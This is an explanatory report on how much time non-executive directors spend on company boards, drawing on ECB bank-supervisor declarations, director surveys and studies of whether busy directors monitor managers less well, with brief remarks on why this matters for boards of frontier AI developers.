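# How much time company directors have, and whether it is enough to oversee frontier AI risk

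## What do non-executive directors do, and why might they lack the time?

Non-executive directors sit on a company's board but do not manage the company from day to day. They attend board meetings, read board papers, question managers and, when things go badly enough, replace the chief executive. They do this part-time, alongside a job or seats on other boards, or in retirement. Large companies rely on them as the main internal check on management, so it matters how much time they have. Investors, regulators and economists have argued since the 1990s over whether some directors take on too much.

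### The board and its committees

A company's shareholders elect its board, which appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and the accounts, and answers to shareholders for how managers run the business. Most US boards have eight to 12 directors, according to Tonello's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, which analyzes company filings for the Conference Board, a business research group.

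Executive directors are full-time managers who also sit on the board. An American board often has only one, the chief executive, while British boards usually add the finance director. All other directors are non-executive. The chair, who leads the board, is a separate person from the chief executive in most large British companies. But in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, one person still holds both posts at 39% of companies, according to the *2025 US Board Index*, a yearly count by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart.

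An independent director is a non-executive with no significant business or family tie to the company or its managers, and many non-executives do not qualify. Companies with a main London listing must either follow the provisions of the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) or explain why they do not. The Code lists circumstances that cast doubt on a director's independence, including a job at the company within the past five years, a material business relationship with it within the past three, close family ties to senior staff, representing a large shareholder, and more than nine years on the board. Under the Code, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent.

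American studies use the term "outside directors" but define it differently. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, exclude former employees and people with family or commercial ties to the company, placing them in a separate "gray" group. Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, count every director whom the company does not currently employ.

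Board committees do much of the detailed work. The audit committee checks the accounts and deals with the auditors. The pay committee (called the compensation committee in the US and the remuneration committee in the UK) sets top managers' pay. The nomination committee looks for new directors and plans for the succession of current ones. Some companies also have a risk committee, which reviews the company's risks and its controls against them. Tonello finds one at nearly half of US financial companies but at few others. At companies without one, the audit committee usually oversees risk as well.

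Under the British code, only independent non-executives may sit on the audit and pay committees, although some board chairs may also sit on the pay committee. The work therefore falls on a few people. Four committees is the most common number in the S&P 500, and Tonello finds five or more at 38% of those companies. A board with nine non-executives and four committees of four members has 16 committee seats to fill, or nearly two per non-executive.

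### Monitoring and advising

Economists divide a board's work into monitoring and advising. Monitoring means checking the managers' accounts, their pay and the risks they run, and assessing whether the chief executive should stay. Advising means giving the managers knowledge, contacts and judgement.

Directors seem to prefer setting strategy to overseeing management. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a review of the research, describes a study in which Demb and Neubauer asked directors, most of them from Britain, Germany, France and Canada, to describe their job. Three quarters said that they set strategy and overall direction, but only 45% mentioned overseeing top management, and 23% described themselves as a watchdog for shareholders. Those answers date from around 1990, and the review also cites evidence that boards have since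 become less passive.

Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect wrongdoing by managers directly. It relies on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press to do that, and its own influence is indirect, through choosing the auditor and controlling accounting practices. There is better evidence that boards use their last resort, dismissing the chief executive. Many studies find that poor profits or share returns make a chief executive more likely to lose the job.

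Advising managers and overseeing them also conflict, because both depend on information that managers hold. Managers write most of the board's papers, and the chief executive has a lot of influence over the agenda. A chief executive who tells the board more can get better advice, but also gives it more grounds to refuse a plan or look for a replacement. A chief executive who fears this has a reason to say less. In one formal model that Adams and colleagues discuss, the chief executive knows what each project is worth before choosing it. The board does not, and it can learn about the chief executive's ability only from the choices it observes.

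In a survey of directors, Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, found that those who mainly monitor felt they took less part in boardroom discussion than those whom the chief executive often asked for advice. She concluded that monitoring alone may not be enough for good governance. Anderson, Thornton and Daum (2025), in *2025 U.S. Board Index*, cite a Spencer Stuart study in which only 22% of chief executives said they received effective support from their boards.

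### A director's year

Scheduled meetings are the easiest part of a director's work to count. Spencer Stuart's 2025 index, which draws on company filings, found that the average S&P 500 board met 7.1 times a year (the median was six), down from 8.1 a decade earlier. Audit committees averaged 8.1 meetings, pay committees 5.6 and nominating committees 4.7. A director who sits on the audit and nominating committees therefore has about 20 meetings a year at one company, and a director with three such seats has about 60. The meetings are also unevenly spread, because most large American companies end their financial year in December and their audit committees need to meet in the same weeks of winter.

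Non-executive directors also read board papers, which at a large company can run to hundreds of pages for a single meeting, and take calls between meetings. A committee chair talks to the auditors, the finance chief or the pay consultants, often several times before the committee meets. Under the FRC code, the board reviews its own performance and the company's risk controls every year. For financial years that begin in 2026 or later, it must also publish a declaration on whether the important controls work.

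Boards keep having to cover new subjects. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US listed companies, 71% said their board needs stronger AI skills. Their most common worry about AI, chosen by 69%, was cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property. In any year, directors may also have to deal with a takeover bid, a fraud or the sudden departure of a chief executive, none of which they can schedule in advance.

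All this comes to several weeks of full-time work a year for each board. The average S&P 500 non-executive received $336,352 for it, in cash and shares. Many also have another job. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 46% of newly appointed independent directors were still working, and 15% were sitting chief executives. The other 54% had retired, up from 47% ten years earlier, which may ease the shortage of time a little.

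### When is a director too busy?

The worry about busy directors is that each additional board leaves less time for the others. Suppose a director can spare 600 hours a year for board work. A single company would get all 600, while three would get 200 each if the time were split evenly. If one of the three runs into trouble and takes 350 hours, the other two get 125 each, and their managers may not notice or may welcome the reduced oversight.

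Managers' control of information makes the shortage of time worse. The quickest way for a director to learn about the company is to read the papers managers prepare. Asking for other data, talking to staff several levels down or getting a second opinion takes longer. A director short of time will probably drop these first, and will then depend more on the managers whose work the board should be checking.

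The Busyness Hypothesis, as Ferris and colleagues call it, is that people who serve on many boards overcommit themselves and neglect their duties, which leaves managers with too little oversight and lowers the company's value. Directors' own accounts give it some support. Lack of time was their most common complaint in a 1992 study by Martin Lipton and Jay Lorsch that Ferris and colleagues cite. In a 1998 survey of directors at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, 56% of outside directors had turned down a further seat, most of them because they lacked time. But this also means that many directors already limit how many seats they take. A rival hypothesis is that companies offer more seats to people who are good at the job.

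Researchers define how busy directors are by the number of board seats they hold, because companies publish the other boards their directors sit on but generally do not publish the hours they work.

In most studies, a *busy director* is one who holds three or more board seats at once. Fich and Shivdasani call this cutoff "admittedly somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because the average outside director in their sample held about three seats, because an American investors' association advised a maximum of two, and because earlier studies had used it. A *busy board* is one on which most non-executives are busy directors, though Fich and Shivdasani also count boards on which exactly half are. An *overboarded* director holds more seats than an investor, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends to shareholders how to vote), a company or a law allows. Tonello reports that US companies with a limit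 usually set it at four listed companies in total. A director with three seats is therefore busy by most studies' definition but within the limit at most of these companies.

Directors with many board seats are concentrated at big companies, which mostly explains why estimates of how common they are differ. Ferris and colleagues found that only about 6% of directors at 3,190 US companies in 1995 held three or more seats. Fich and Shivdasani studied 508 of the largest industrial companies between 1989 and 1995 and classed 52% of outside directors as busy.

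Seat counts are a rough measure of directors' time, making some directors look less busy than they are and others busier. Fich and Shivdasani leave out private companies, charities and trusts, and Ferris and colleagues count only seats at companies in their own sample. An investor with one listed board and five start-up boards would therefore count as having a single seat. By contrast, a retired executive with three undemanding boards and no other work counts as busy. The British code says that non-executives should have "sufficient time" for their duties, but does not specify a number of hours.

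### Two measures of how a company is doing

Studies of busy boards mostly report their results in two ratios. One is return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of the company's assets. A company with $2 billion of assets and a $100 million profit has a return on assets of 5%. If companies with busy boards had a return on assets one percentage point lower, the difference at a company of this size would be $20 million of profit a year.

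Tobin's Q is the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. If investors value a company's shares at $2.2 billion and its debt at $800 million, and its assets would cost $2 billion to replace, its Q is $3 billion divided by $2 billion, or 1.5. A Q above 1 means investors think the business is worth more than the things it owns. Replacement cost is hard to measure, so researchers commonly use the value of the assets in the company's accounts instead, and some then call this the market-to-book ratio.

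Neither number measures the board's performance alone. Fich and Shivdasani point out that the market-to-book ratio also reflects a company's opportunities for growth, so a young software company may score high whoever sits on its board. Comparisons can also mislead because companies choose their own boards. Adams and colleagues imagine two companies, one with a large board and weak results, the other with a small board and strong results. If the first company's business is harder to run and it has already picked the board size that suits it best, shrinking its board would make things worse, even though the comparison suggests it would help. The same caution applies to busy directors, whom companies also choose for reasons.

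Both ratios measure what a company is worth to its investors. A danger to outsiders affects the ratios only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

That limitation matters most at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The catastrophic risk is that one of their models contributes to mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control. A developer's board, or one of its committees, may make the final decision on whether to release a model that the company's own tests suggest is dangerous. Part-time directors would then be voting, and how much time they had to read the test results would matter to many people besides shareholders.

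## How many hours do directors spend on one company?

Directors of large companies mostly say they give each board between 200 and 350 hours a year, or five to nine weeks of full-time work. Nearly all the evidence is estimates like these. According to Board Agenda's *UK non-executive directors pay falls in real terms* (2025), the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal found that the few UK companies that disclose how much time they expect from directors put it at 14 to 30 days a year. The largest collection of estimates comes from banks, because their supervisors ask for them.

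### What bank directors tell their supervisor

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banking groups, 114 of them in 2025. When one of these banks appoints a director, the ECB checks whether that person is "fit and proper". The bank must list every position the appointee holds and the hours or days each one takes, along with committee seats and numbers of meetings. The appointee must also declare that they have enough time for all these commitments, plus training and emergencies.

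The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (2026) pools 4,200 of these assessments, 461 of them for chairs, from 692 parent banks and subsidiaries between early 2022 and early 2025. (The SSM, or Single Supervisory Mechanism, is the euro area's system of bank supervision.) Non-executive directors declared an average of 28 days a year for the bank in question, about a quarter more than the 22.2 days in the 2019 report of the same title, which used 586 assessments from 2018. In the 2026 report, declared time ranges from 10 to 60 days for directors and from 15 to 200 for chairs.

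Directors declared 52.7 days a year at banks with more than €100 billion of assets and 30.3 days at banks with less than €2 billion. The gap is wider for chairs. *Non-executive directors* (Hennes, Janulaitis and colleagues, 2026), an article in the ECB's supervision newsletter, gives 104 days at the larger banks, or two days a week, and 39 at the smaller ones.

In the 2019 data, committee members also declared about twice as much time as directors with no committee seat. Directors with no seat declared 15.7 days, members of audit or risk committees 30.6, members of other committees 30.7, and chairs of audit or risk committees 33.8. The ECB finds the same pattern in the newer data, with audit and risk committee members now declaring slightly more time than members of other committees. Bank size may explain some of the gap between directors with and without committee seats, since a small subsidiary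 needs fewer committees than a large parent bank.

The 2019 report gives the clearest figures by type of business, but only for parent banks. Directors declared 13.2 days at custodians and asset managers, 24.5 at small domestic lenders, 41.2 at retail lenders, 47.5 at diversified lenders, and 49.3 at universal banks that regulators list as a danger to the world financial system if they fail. Declared time has since risen for every type, and directors of complex groups still declare more than directors of specialised lenders.

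The ECB also divides each director's days by the number of board meetings a year, which gives 3.9 days per meeting, up from 2.8 in 2019. The total includes committees, training and calls, so the meeting itself takes less time than that. The measure is more useful as a check on low figures. In 2019, 37% of directors declared fewer than two days per meeting. If the meeting takes a day, that leaves less than a day for everything else, including reading and travel.

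These directors have plenty of other work. They hold four directorships on average, counting charities and companies in the same group. Some 1.3% hold more than 15, which EU limits on bank directorships allow because some seats do not count towards them. Directors declared 195.5 days of work a year across all their positions, or three quarters of all weekdays, and about a seventh of that was for the bank under assessment. The total includes full-time jobs. In 2019 about a quarter of directors declared more than 240 days, several of them because they were also executives somewhere.

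### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the 2026 numbers are hard to reconcile. The average for the smallest banks is 30.3 days, but the average for all banks is 28 days. If time rose consistently with bank size, every group's average would be above the overall average, which is impossible. Directors of mid-sized banks may declare less time than directors of the smallest banks, or the ECB may have calculated the two figures from different sets of directors.

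It seems more likely that the charts use different sets of data, because the ECB filtered its data separately for each chart and does not list what each filter removed. The 2019 data also suggest this. Directors at the smallest banks (then those below €3 billion) declared 13 days that year, so the later figure would mean their time had more than doubled while the overall average rose by a quarter. The ECB does not explain the discrepancy. Directors at larger banks probably still declare more time than those at smaller ones, because in 2019 declared time rose with each size band, from 13 days to 17.9, 29.1 and 37.3. The exact number of days in each band is less certain.

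The range of 10 to 60 days is also odd. If nobody declared more than 60 days, the largest banks' average of 52.7 would mean that almost all their directors were close to the maximum. The 2019 sample was a seventh of the size but ranged from 2 to 116 days. A bigger sample would normally include more extreme cases, so the ECB may have left them out. It also reports that one director declared 34 days per board meeting, which is possible under a 60-day maximum only if the board met once a year. The ECB warns that banks may have filled in some forms wrongly.

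The 2026 report gives two averages for chairs, 64.2 days and 56.9 days. It compares the second with 41.6 days in 2019, so the rise is about 15 days, or about 23 if the first average is right. Hennes and colleagues use 64, which suggests that the ECB regards the higher figure as correct, but neither text explains the difference.

### Surveys outside banking

The best-known US numbers come from a survey of 1,205 directors by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024). Directors based in the US spent an average of 242 hours a year on a public company's board and 148 on a private company's. These hours cover meetings, preparation, travel, and contact with managers and other directors between meetings.

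An undated edition of the survey, almost certainly from 2023, gives 321 hours for public companies and 150 for private ones. The 2024 article describes private-company hours as roughly flat, which fits a change from 150 to 148. It also reports that 32% of respondents in 2023 wanted to spend less time discussing activist investors, which is consistent with the undated edition's figure of about one third.

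If both surveys are right, public-company directors cut their hours by 79, or a quarter, within a year. Yet 70% of the 2024 respondents said their hours had gone up. Spencer Stuart suggests that boards were returning to normal after the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine, but the earlier survey's sample is a simpler explanation. Of its 743 respondents, only 95 gave their hours, in a follow-up. Spencer Stuart also asked them about their most complex board, which would push the figure up. The overall average was 278 hours, which implies that about 71 of the 95 were describing a public company and 24 a private one. If ten of those 71 reported 800 hours instead of 240, that would account for the whole difference.

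The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the American directors' body, has a longer series. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports that independent directors' time rose from under 250 hours a year to over 300 in a decade. NACD ran the survey behind this figure in October and November 2024, according to Board Agenda's *NACD 2025 Governance Outlook*. Sikora doubts that the hours can keep growing, because directors who spend much more time at the company may no longer look independent of its managers. A newer survey by NACD (2026) drew 192 respondents, but only members can see the results.

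British and Irish directors report the same trend. Korn Ferry (2026), another recruitment firm, surveyed more than 200 non-executives who sit on over 500 boards between them, and 80% said the role had taken more time over the past five years. Its public summary gives no hours. The best British source on hours is Deloitte's *Non-executive director fees* (2023), which reports polls from two webinars in spring 2023. Of those polled, 45% estimated that a UK listed company takes 35 to 45 days a year, 27% chose 30 days and 22% chose 50 days or more. Deloitte puts the typical figure in 2013 at 22 to 36 days. The 2023 estimates are well above the 14 to 30 days that companies themselves disclose, perhaps because companies state the least they will accept.

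Directors spend less time on smaller organisations. IoD Ireland's *Board Director Remuneration and Governance Survey 2025/26* (2025) covers 231 members of the Irish Institute of Directors. Of those at regulated financial firms, 55% said they spent six days or more a quarter, compared with 44% of those at other companies, most of which were small or medium-sized private businesses.

New Zealand's Institute of Directors runs a larger yearly survey with the accounting firm EY, covering about 1,150 directors of companies, charities and state bodies. Annual hours rose from 132 to 178 in the 2024 edition, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Directors working more hours for less, report finds*. The median fell to 161 a year later, according to Edgar (2025), *Governance insights from the Directors’ Fees Report 2025-26*. These swings suggest that the mix of respondents affects the reported hours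 as much as any change in the work.

Two consultancies have asked directors of companies around the world how much time the role takes. In Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*, an undated study of public companies, most respondents estimated 20 to 40 days a year for a director and 40 to 60 for a chair. But each range has a margin of 20 days either way, so an ordinary director's answer could be anywhere from 0 to 60 days.

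McKinsey's *Toward a value-creating board*, from the mid-2010s, is useful mainly as history. Directors reported spending an average of 33 days a year, five more than in 2011. In both surveys their ideal was 38 days, or about 304 hours, which is close to what NACD's respondents now report. McKinsey also grouped boards by how well their members rated them on specific tasks. Directors on the best-rated boards spent 41 days, those on the worst-rated 32, and those on a middle group that McKinsey calls complacent only 28. Members of the complacent boards were the most likely to say that their board had a very high impact, so they did not seem to notice any shortfall in their time.

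### The same figures in hours

Surveys and appointment letters often give the time commitment as "a few days a month". At eight hours a day, one day a month is 96 hours a year, two are 192, three are 288 and four are 384. The ECB's average of 28 days a year is a little over two days a month, and the average for its largest banks is more than four. The table converts the main results at the same rate.

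| Source | Directors | As reported | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, 2026 | Euro-area banks, average | 28 days | 224 |
| ECB, 2026 | Banks below €2 billion | 30.3 days | 242 |
| ECB, 2026 | Banks above €100 billion | 52.7 days | 422 |
| ECB, 2026 | Bank chairs | 64.2 or 56.9 days | 514 or 455 |
| ECB, 2019 | Euro-area banks, average | 22.2 days | 178 |
| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | US public companies | 242 hours | 242 |
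| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | US private companies | 148 hours | 148 |
| Spencer Stuart, probably 2023 | US public companies, most complex board | 321 hours | 321 |
| Spencer Stuart, probably 2023 | US private companies, most complex board | 150 hours | 150 |
| Sikora, for NACD, late 2024 | US independent directors | Over 300 hours | Over 300 |
| Deloitte, 2023 | UK listed companies, most common answer | 35 to 45 days | 280 to 360 |
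| Board Agenda, 2025 | UK companies that state an expected time | 14 to 30 days | 112 to 240 |
| IoD Ireland, 2025 | Irish directors, about half of them | 6 days or more a quarter | 192 or more |
| Edgar, 2025 | New Zealand organisations, median | 161 hours | 161 |
| Egon Zehnder, undated | Public companies worldwide | 20 to 40 days | 160 to 320 |
| McKinsey, mid-2010s | Companies worldwide, average | 33 days | 264 |

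For an ordinary non-executive director at a large listed company, 250 to 300 hours a year seems a reasonable estimate. The figure is about 150 at private companies and small organisations, and over 400 at the largest banks.

### Where the hours go

The surveys have more data on committee work than on preparation. Spencer Stuart asked directors how many hours a month they spend on each committee of their most demanding board, including reading. At public companies, 43% of those who answered for the audit committee spend six hours or more a month, against 27% for the pay committee and 15% for the nominating committee. Using the middle of each answer band, and ten hours for the top band, gives averages of roughly 67 hours a year for audit, 53 for pay and 44 for nominating. These are probably underestimates, because the top band has no upper limit and the lowest starts at zero.

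That works out to eight to ten hours per committee meeting, or about a working day, given how often S&P 500 committees meet. A director on the audit and nominating committees would spend about 111 hours a year on them, roughly a third of the 321 hours in the same survey. The 111 hours are close to the extra 15 days (120 hours) that committee members declared to the ECB in 2019.

Meetings probably take up less than a third of the total. If a board meeting lasts six hours and a committee meeting two, a director on the audit and nominating committees of an average S&P 500 company sits in meetings for about 68 hours a year. That leaves 174 of the 242 hours for reading, travel and calls. Longer meetings would raise that share, but most of the work at large companies still seems to happen outside the boardroom.

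In the New Zealand survey, the median fell from 178 to 161 hours in one year. According to Edgar, the fall came from duties other than meetings and preparing for them, such as site visits, coaching the chief executive, training and conferences. One year's change is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if directors short of time kept up with the board papers and cut back elsewhere.

McKinsey split the 33 days by subject and found that directors spent nine on strategy and only three on organisational health and talent. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% said their board meetings were long enough to cover the important topics, but 70% wanted more discussion of strategy and performance, and 41% wanted more on AI.

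### How far to trust the numbers

People remember their own hours badly, and many directors also have a reason to overstate them. Bank directors declare their time to a supervisor who decides whether it is enough. In 2018 the ECB attached conditions, obligations or recommendations on time commitment to about one in five of its decisions on non-executives. In 2019 it published the average declared time, so banks have since known roughly what their peers declare. Hennes and colleagues attribute the increase in declared hours partly to stricter checks. Those checks may have made directors work longer or only declare more hours, and the forms don't show which.

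The estimates may also be too low, because appointees often make them before starting the job and tend to underestimate the time it will take. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 30% of directors said board work took more time than they had expected, and 1% said it took less.

Outside banking, directors have a motive to exaggerate their hours because longer hours help justify higher fees. Deloitte's report argues that it is time to review directors' fees, and multiplies the days they report by a daily rate to show what the fees might be. In Korn Ferry's survey, 95% said their fees do not reflect the time and accountability the job requires. Respondents also choose whether to take part. They are members of directors' institutes, clients of recruitment firms or people who attend webinars about board pay, and they may be more diligent than other directors or have more time to answer surveys.

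Even directors who answer honestly count different things. Spencer Stuart counts travel, and the ECB includes it in the time directors need for meetings. Six eight-hour trips a year would take 48 hours, a fifth of the 242-hour average, and a director may or may not spend that time reading. The ECB's 224-hour average also depends on the length of a bank director's "day". It falls to 168 hours if a day is really six hours long, and rises to 280 if it is ten.

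The averages also obscure how little time some directors give. In the 2019 data, the middle half of non-executives declared between 9.8 and 30 days a year. About a quarter declared fewer than ten days, or under 80 hours, for a bank in one of the euro area's largest groups. The newer report gives no such breakdown, but the ECB still describes the share of directors who declare minimal engagement as "non-negligible".

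## Are directors with many seats worse monitors or simply better directors?

Studies that compare companies suggest that both answers are partly true. Directors with many seats tend to come from successful companies, and boards full of them seem slightly worse at checking managers. Most measured effects are small, and researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether there is any effect. Much of the disagreement arises because they count busy directors differently and because directors and companies choose each other.

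### Two explanations for a long list of seats

The reputation hypothesis holds that having many board seats is a sign of skill. As Fich and Shivdasani recount, Eugene Fama (1980) and then Fama and Michael Jensen (1983) argued that outside directors compete in a market for board seats, where they build reputations as skilled monitors. Directors get more offers if their companies do well and fewer if their companies fail.

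The prospect of more board seats also gives directors a reason to do the job well, which matters because most have little money at stake. *Corporate governance, chief executive officer compensation, and firm performance* (Core, Holthausen and Larcker, 1999) reports that the median outside director at large US companies in the early 1980s held about $58,000 of shares, or three years of fees.

There is good evidence that directors gain seats when their companies do well. Ferris and colleagues found that directors of more profitable companies held more seats and were more likely to gain another within a year, after allowing for company size and the director's age. They also cite studies which found that outside directors who left the boards of financially distressed companies held about a third fewer seats three years later, and that top executives of companies that cut their dividend were half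 as likely to gain new seats.

Supporters of the busyness hypothesis also doubt that the market rewards good monitoring. Ferris and colleagues cite Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), who found that when the chief executive took part in choosing directors, companies were more likely to pick people who already had several seats. On this view, having many seats may be a sign that managers find a director agreeable.

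Both hypotheses could be true, since a skilled director can still take on too much. *Labor market consequences for busy directors* (2019) presents both and treats the choice between them as unsettled.

### Pay, committee work and dismissals

If busy directors monitor less, the effect should show up in decisions that only the board can make, such as setting the chief executive's pay. Core and colleagues studied this pay at 205 large US companies, using a pay consultancy's survey data from 1982 to 1984. They counted directors with a job as busy if they sat on three or more other boards, and retired directors if they sat on six or more. Although this was a high threshold, 45% of outside directors met it.

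After controlling for the company's size, growth prospects, performance, risk and industry, each extra percentage point in the share of outside directors who were busy was associated with $2,016 more in yearly pay for the chief executive. On a board with nine outside directors, one more busy director adds 11 percentage points, which corresponds to about $22,000, or just under 3% of the median chief executive's $800,000. By comparison, chief executives who also chaired the board received about $153,000 more. The estimate for busy directors is only weakly significant for total pay, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily produce it, but the evidence is stronger for salary and bonus.

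Higher pay need not mean weak oversight, because a harder job may call for a more expensive manager. Core and colleagues therefore calculated how much extra pay their 12 measures of boards and share ownership predicted at each company. Companies whose predicted extra pay was one standard deviation higher had a return on assets 1.4 percentage points lower the following year. Fich and Shivdasani cite this as evidence that busy directors overpay chief executives and so harm results. But busy directors are only one of the 12 measures, and the test does not separate their effect from that of the others.

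Ferris and colleagues, however, studied the 1995 filings of 300 companies and concluded that busy directors do not shirk. At the 200 largest, outside directors with three or more seats sat on an average of 1.69 committees, compared with 1.39 for other outside directors. The busier directors' committees met a total of 6.4 times a year, compared with 5.4 for the others, and the busier directors were more likely to chair the audit or pay committee.

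This shows that companies trust busy directors with important work, but it is weak evidence of how well they do it. The filings give committee membership and the number of meetings, and Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effort. The extra committee seats also add to the load, since a director with 1.69 committees on each of three boards has about five committees to prepare for. Other researchers have found the opposite, that busy directors serve on fewer committees.

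Ferris and colleagues also compared 133 companies that shareholders sued for securities fraud between 1996 and 1998 with unsued companies from the same industries. Directors at the sued companies held 1.77 seats on average, and directors at the others held 1.75. After allowing for other causes of lawsuits, they found that the link between extra seats and being sued was positive but at most weakly statistically significant.

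The most direct evidence that busy boards monitor less comes from dismissals of chief executives. Fich and Shivdasani used 2,844 yearly observations of chief executives at their 508 companies, which forced out 58 of these executives. A 50% fall in return on assets relative to the industry raised the chance of dismissal by 3.52 percentage points at companies without a busy board, but by only 0.59 points at companies with one. Boards with a majority of independent directors usually respond more strongly to poor results. For these boards, the increase was 6.94 points when the independent directors were not busy and 1.54 points when they were, which is about as weak as the response of boards dominated by insiders.

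The gap is large, but it is based on few cases. Only 21% of the boards in the sample were busy, so if dismissals were spread evenly, about 12 of the 58 happened under a busy board. Two or three more dismissals under busy boards would have changed the estimate noticeably. A busy board may also have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, to keep a chief executive after a bad year.

### Company value depends on how researchers count

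Ferris and colleagues found no significant link between the average number of seats a company's directors held in 1995 and its market-to-book ratio in 1997, after allowing for size, profitability and other differences. The estimated effect was small and positive. Before those adjustments, companies with at least one director holding three or more seats had a higher average ratio in 1995, at 2.43 against 1.87 for the rest, but they were also six times larger. Ferris and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support limits on seats.

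Fich and Shivdasani followed the companies in their sample for seven years and compared each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies, such as history or line of business, could not distort the result. A company's market-to-book ratio was 0.042 lower when it had a busy board. At a company with a ratio of 1.5, that is a little under 3%. Their conclusion describes this as 4.2%, but the estimate is in points of the ratio. They compare the drop with an earlier estimate that the ratio falls by about 0.04 when a board grows from eight directors to nine.

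Return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower at companies with a busy board, or about $5 million a year for a company with $2 billion of assets. Fich and Shivdasani themselves say the effect on profitability is not particularly large.

The two studies disagree mainly because they measure busyness differently. Ferris and colleagues used the average number of seats per director, and when Fich and Shivdasani did the same with their own data, they found no significant effect either. Fich and Shivdasani prefer to measure whether at least half of the outside directors are busy, meaning they hold three or more seats, because one person with many seats can pull up the average. In 1993, MGM Grand had three outside directors, who held eight, two and one seats, an average of 3.7. Clorox's outside directors averaged only 2.7 seats, but three of the six held three or more, so its board counts as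 busy under this measure and MGM Grand's does not.

A sensible argument for the majority rule is that directors with time to spare can cover for one or two colleagues who have none. The data fit this, since the link between busy directors and a lower ratio was stronger on boards where at least half the directors were busy. Still, the finding appears under one reasonable measure and disappears under another, so it is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

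### What investors do when a busy director arrives or leaves

Researchers also test this with share prices, by measuring how far a company's shares move on the day of an announcement beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. Fich and Shivdasani begin with Elaine Chao, who sat on six company boards when the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2000 that she would join President-elect George W. Bush's cabinet, which meant giving up those seats. Shares in all six companies rose, by an average of 3.8% more than expected over two days. Investors may have been pleased that an overstretched director was leaving, or that the companies would have an ally in government.

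The study also covered 243 outside directors who left voluntarily. Shares rose by 1.33% when a busy director left and by 0.9% when a director who was not busy left. Busyness can therefore explain only the difference of about 0.4 percentage points. Shares rose by 2.2% in the 18 cases where the board was no longer busy after the departure, and by 0.7% in the 27 cases where it stayed busy.

Announcements of new seats are stronger evidence, because the news comes from another company. When a director joined a new board and ended up with three or more seats, shares in the companies they already served fell by an average of 1.04% (106 cases). If the new seat made an existing company's board a busy one, that company's shares fell by 1.8%, though there were only 23 such cases. When the director still had fewer than three seats, share prices barely changed. The most likely explanation is that investors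 expected the existing companies to get less of the director's time. But a director may also accept a new seat because an existing company's prospects have worsened, and investors may know that.

Investors seem to like a company's first busy director. Ferris and colleagues found that shares rose by 2.12% at 41 companies that had no busy directors and then appointed one. Across all 291 appointments of busy directors in their study, shares rose by an insignificant 0.2%.

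Fich and Shivdasani argue that the same data show a loss once a board has several busy directors. In their 2003 paper, Ferris and colleagues report an average rise of 0.41% for 84 companies that increased their number of busy directors. If those 84 include the 41 first-time appointments, the other 43 companies must have lost 1.22% on average. But the paper's text describes the 84 as companies that already had a busy director. In that case the two groups do not overlap, and adding another busy director went with a small, statistically insignificant rise. The paper's table heading fits either reading, so the 1.22% loss is uncertain.

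### Young companies and other countries

Whether busy directors help or harm a company may depend on what it needs from its board. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) found that busy directors raised the value of US companies that had recently listed on the stock market. They attribute this to the directors' experience with the marketing, legal and accounting problems of going public. The benefit shrank five to ten years after listing. This account comes from *Better directors or distracted directors?*, by Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao, which tested the same idea outside the United States.

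Stephen Ferris also led the 2003 study that found no harm, but the international study did find some. It covered 20,612 yearly observations of listed companies between 1999 and 2012. Companies with busy boards had a market-to-book ratio 0.018 lower and a return on assets 1.2 percentage points lower. The effect on value is less than half of what Fich and Shivdasani found and only weakly significant, while the effect on profitability is about five times theirs. Boards were busy in 68% of observations.

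According to the paper's summary, a one percent increase in busy independent directors lowers the market-to-book ratio by about 0.05. This looks like a mistake, because the measure is a share that runs from zero to one, so 0.05 is the estimated drop when a board goes from no busy directors to all busy directors. Replacing one non-busy director out of eight with a busy one would lower the ratio by about 0.006.

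At companies seven years old or younger, the link between busy directors and value turns positive. A board made up entirely of busy directors was associated with a market-to-book ratio about 0.18 higher than a board with none, and the benefit had disappeared by age 11. Busy directors were still associated with a lower return on assets at young companies, though by about half a percentage point instead of 1.75. The abstract's statement that the harm "is reversed for younger firms" therefore holds only for value. The regressions also include no separate term for being young, so if investors value young companies differently for other reasons, the estimated effect of busy directors will include some of that difference.

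Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao attribute the pattern to a board's two jobs, advising and monitoring. Young companies need advice and contacts, which well-connected directors can supply, while older companies need monitoring, which takes time. Several frontier AI developers are young, but overseeing catastrophic risk is a form of monitoring, so the benefit these studies find from busy directors would not help much with it.

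Results from single-country studies are mixed. Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao cite research linking busy directors to more valuable companies in Italy and to weaker ones in Germany. One study of Indian companies found that they were worth less when their independent directors held more seats, while another found that they were worth more.

Theory offers a reason to expect mixed results. *Busy Directors* (Ljungqvist and Raff, 2017) models boards whose members react to each other. If one director does less, the others may do more, sometimes more than enough to compensate. What a director learns at one company can also make them a better monitor at another. So a company can gain when one of its directors becomes busier elsewhere. *Busy Directors* warns that a single limit on board seats for all companies could harm some of them.

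### Why comparing companies cannot settle the question

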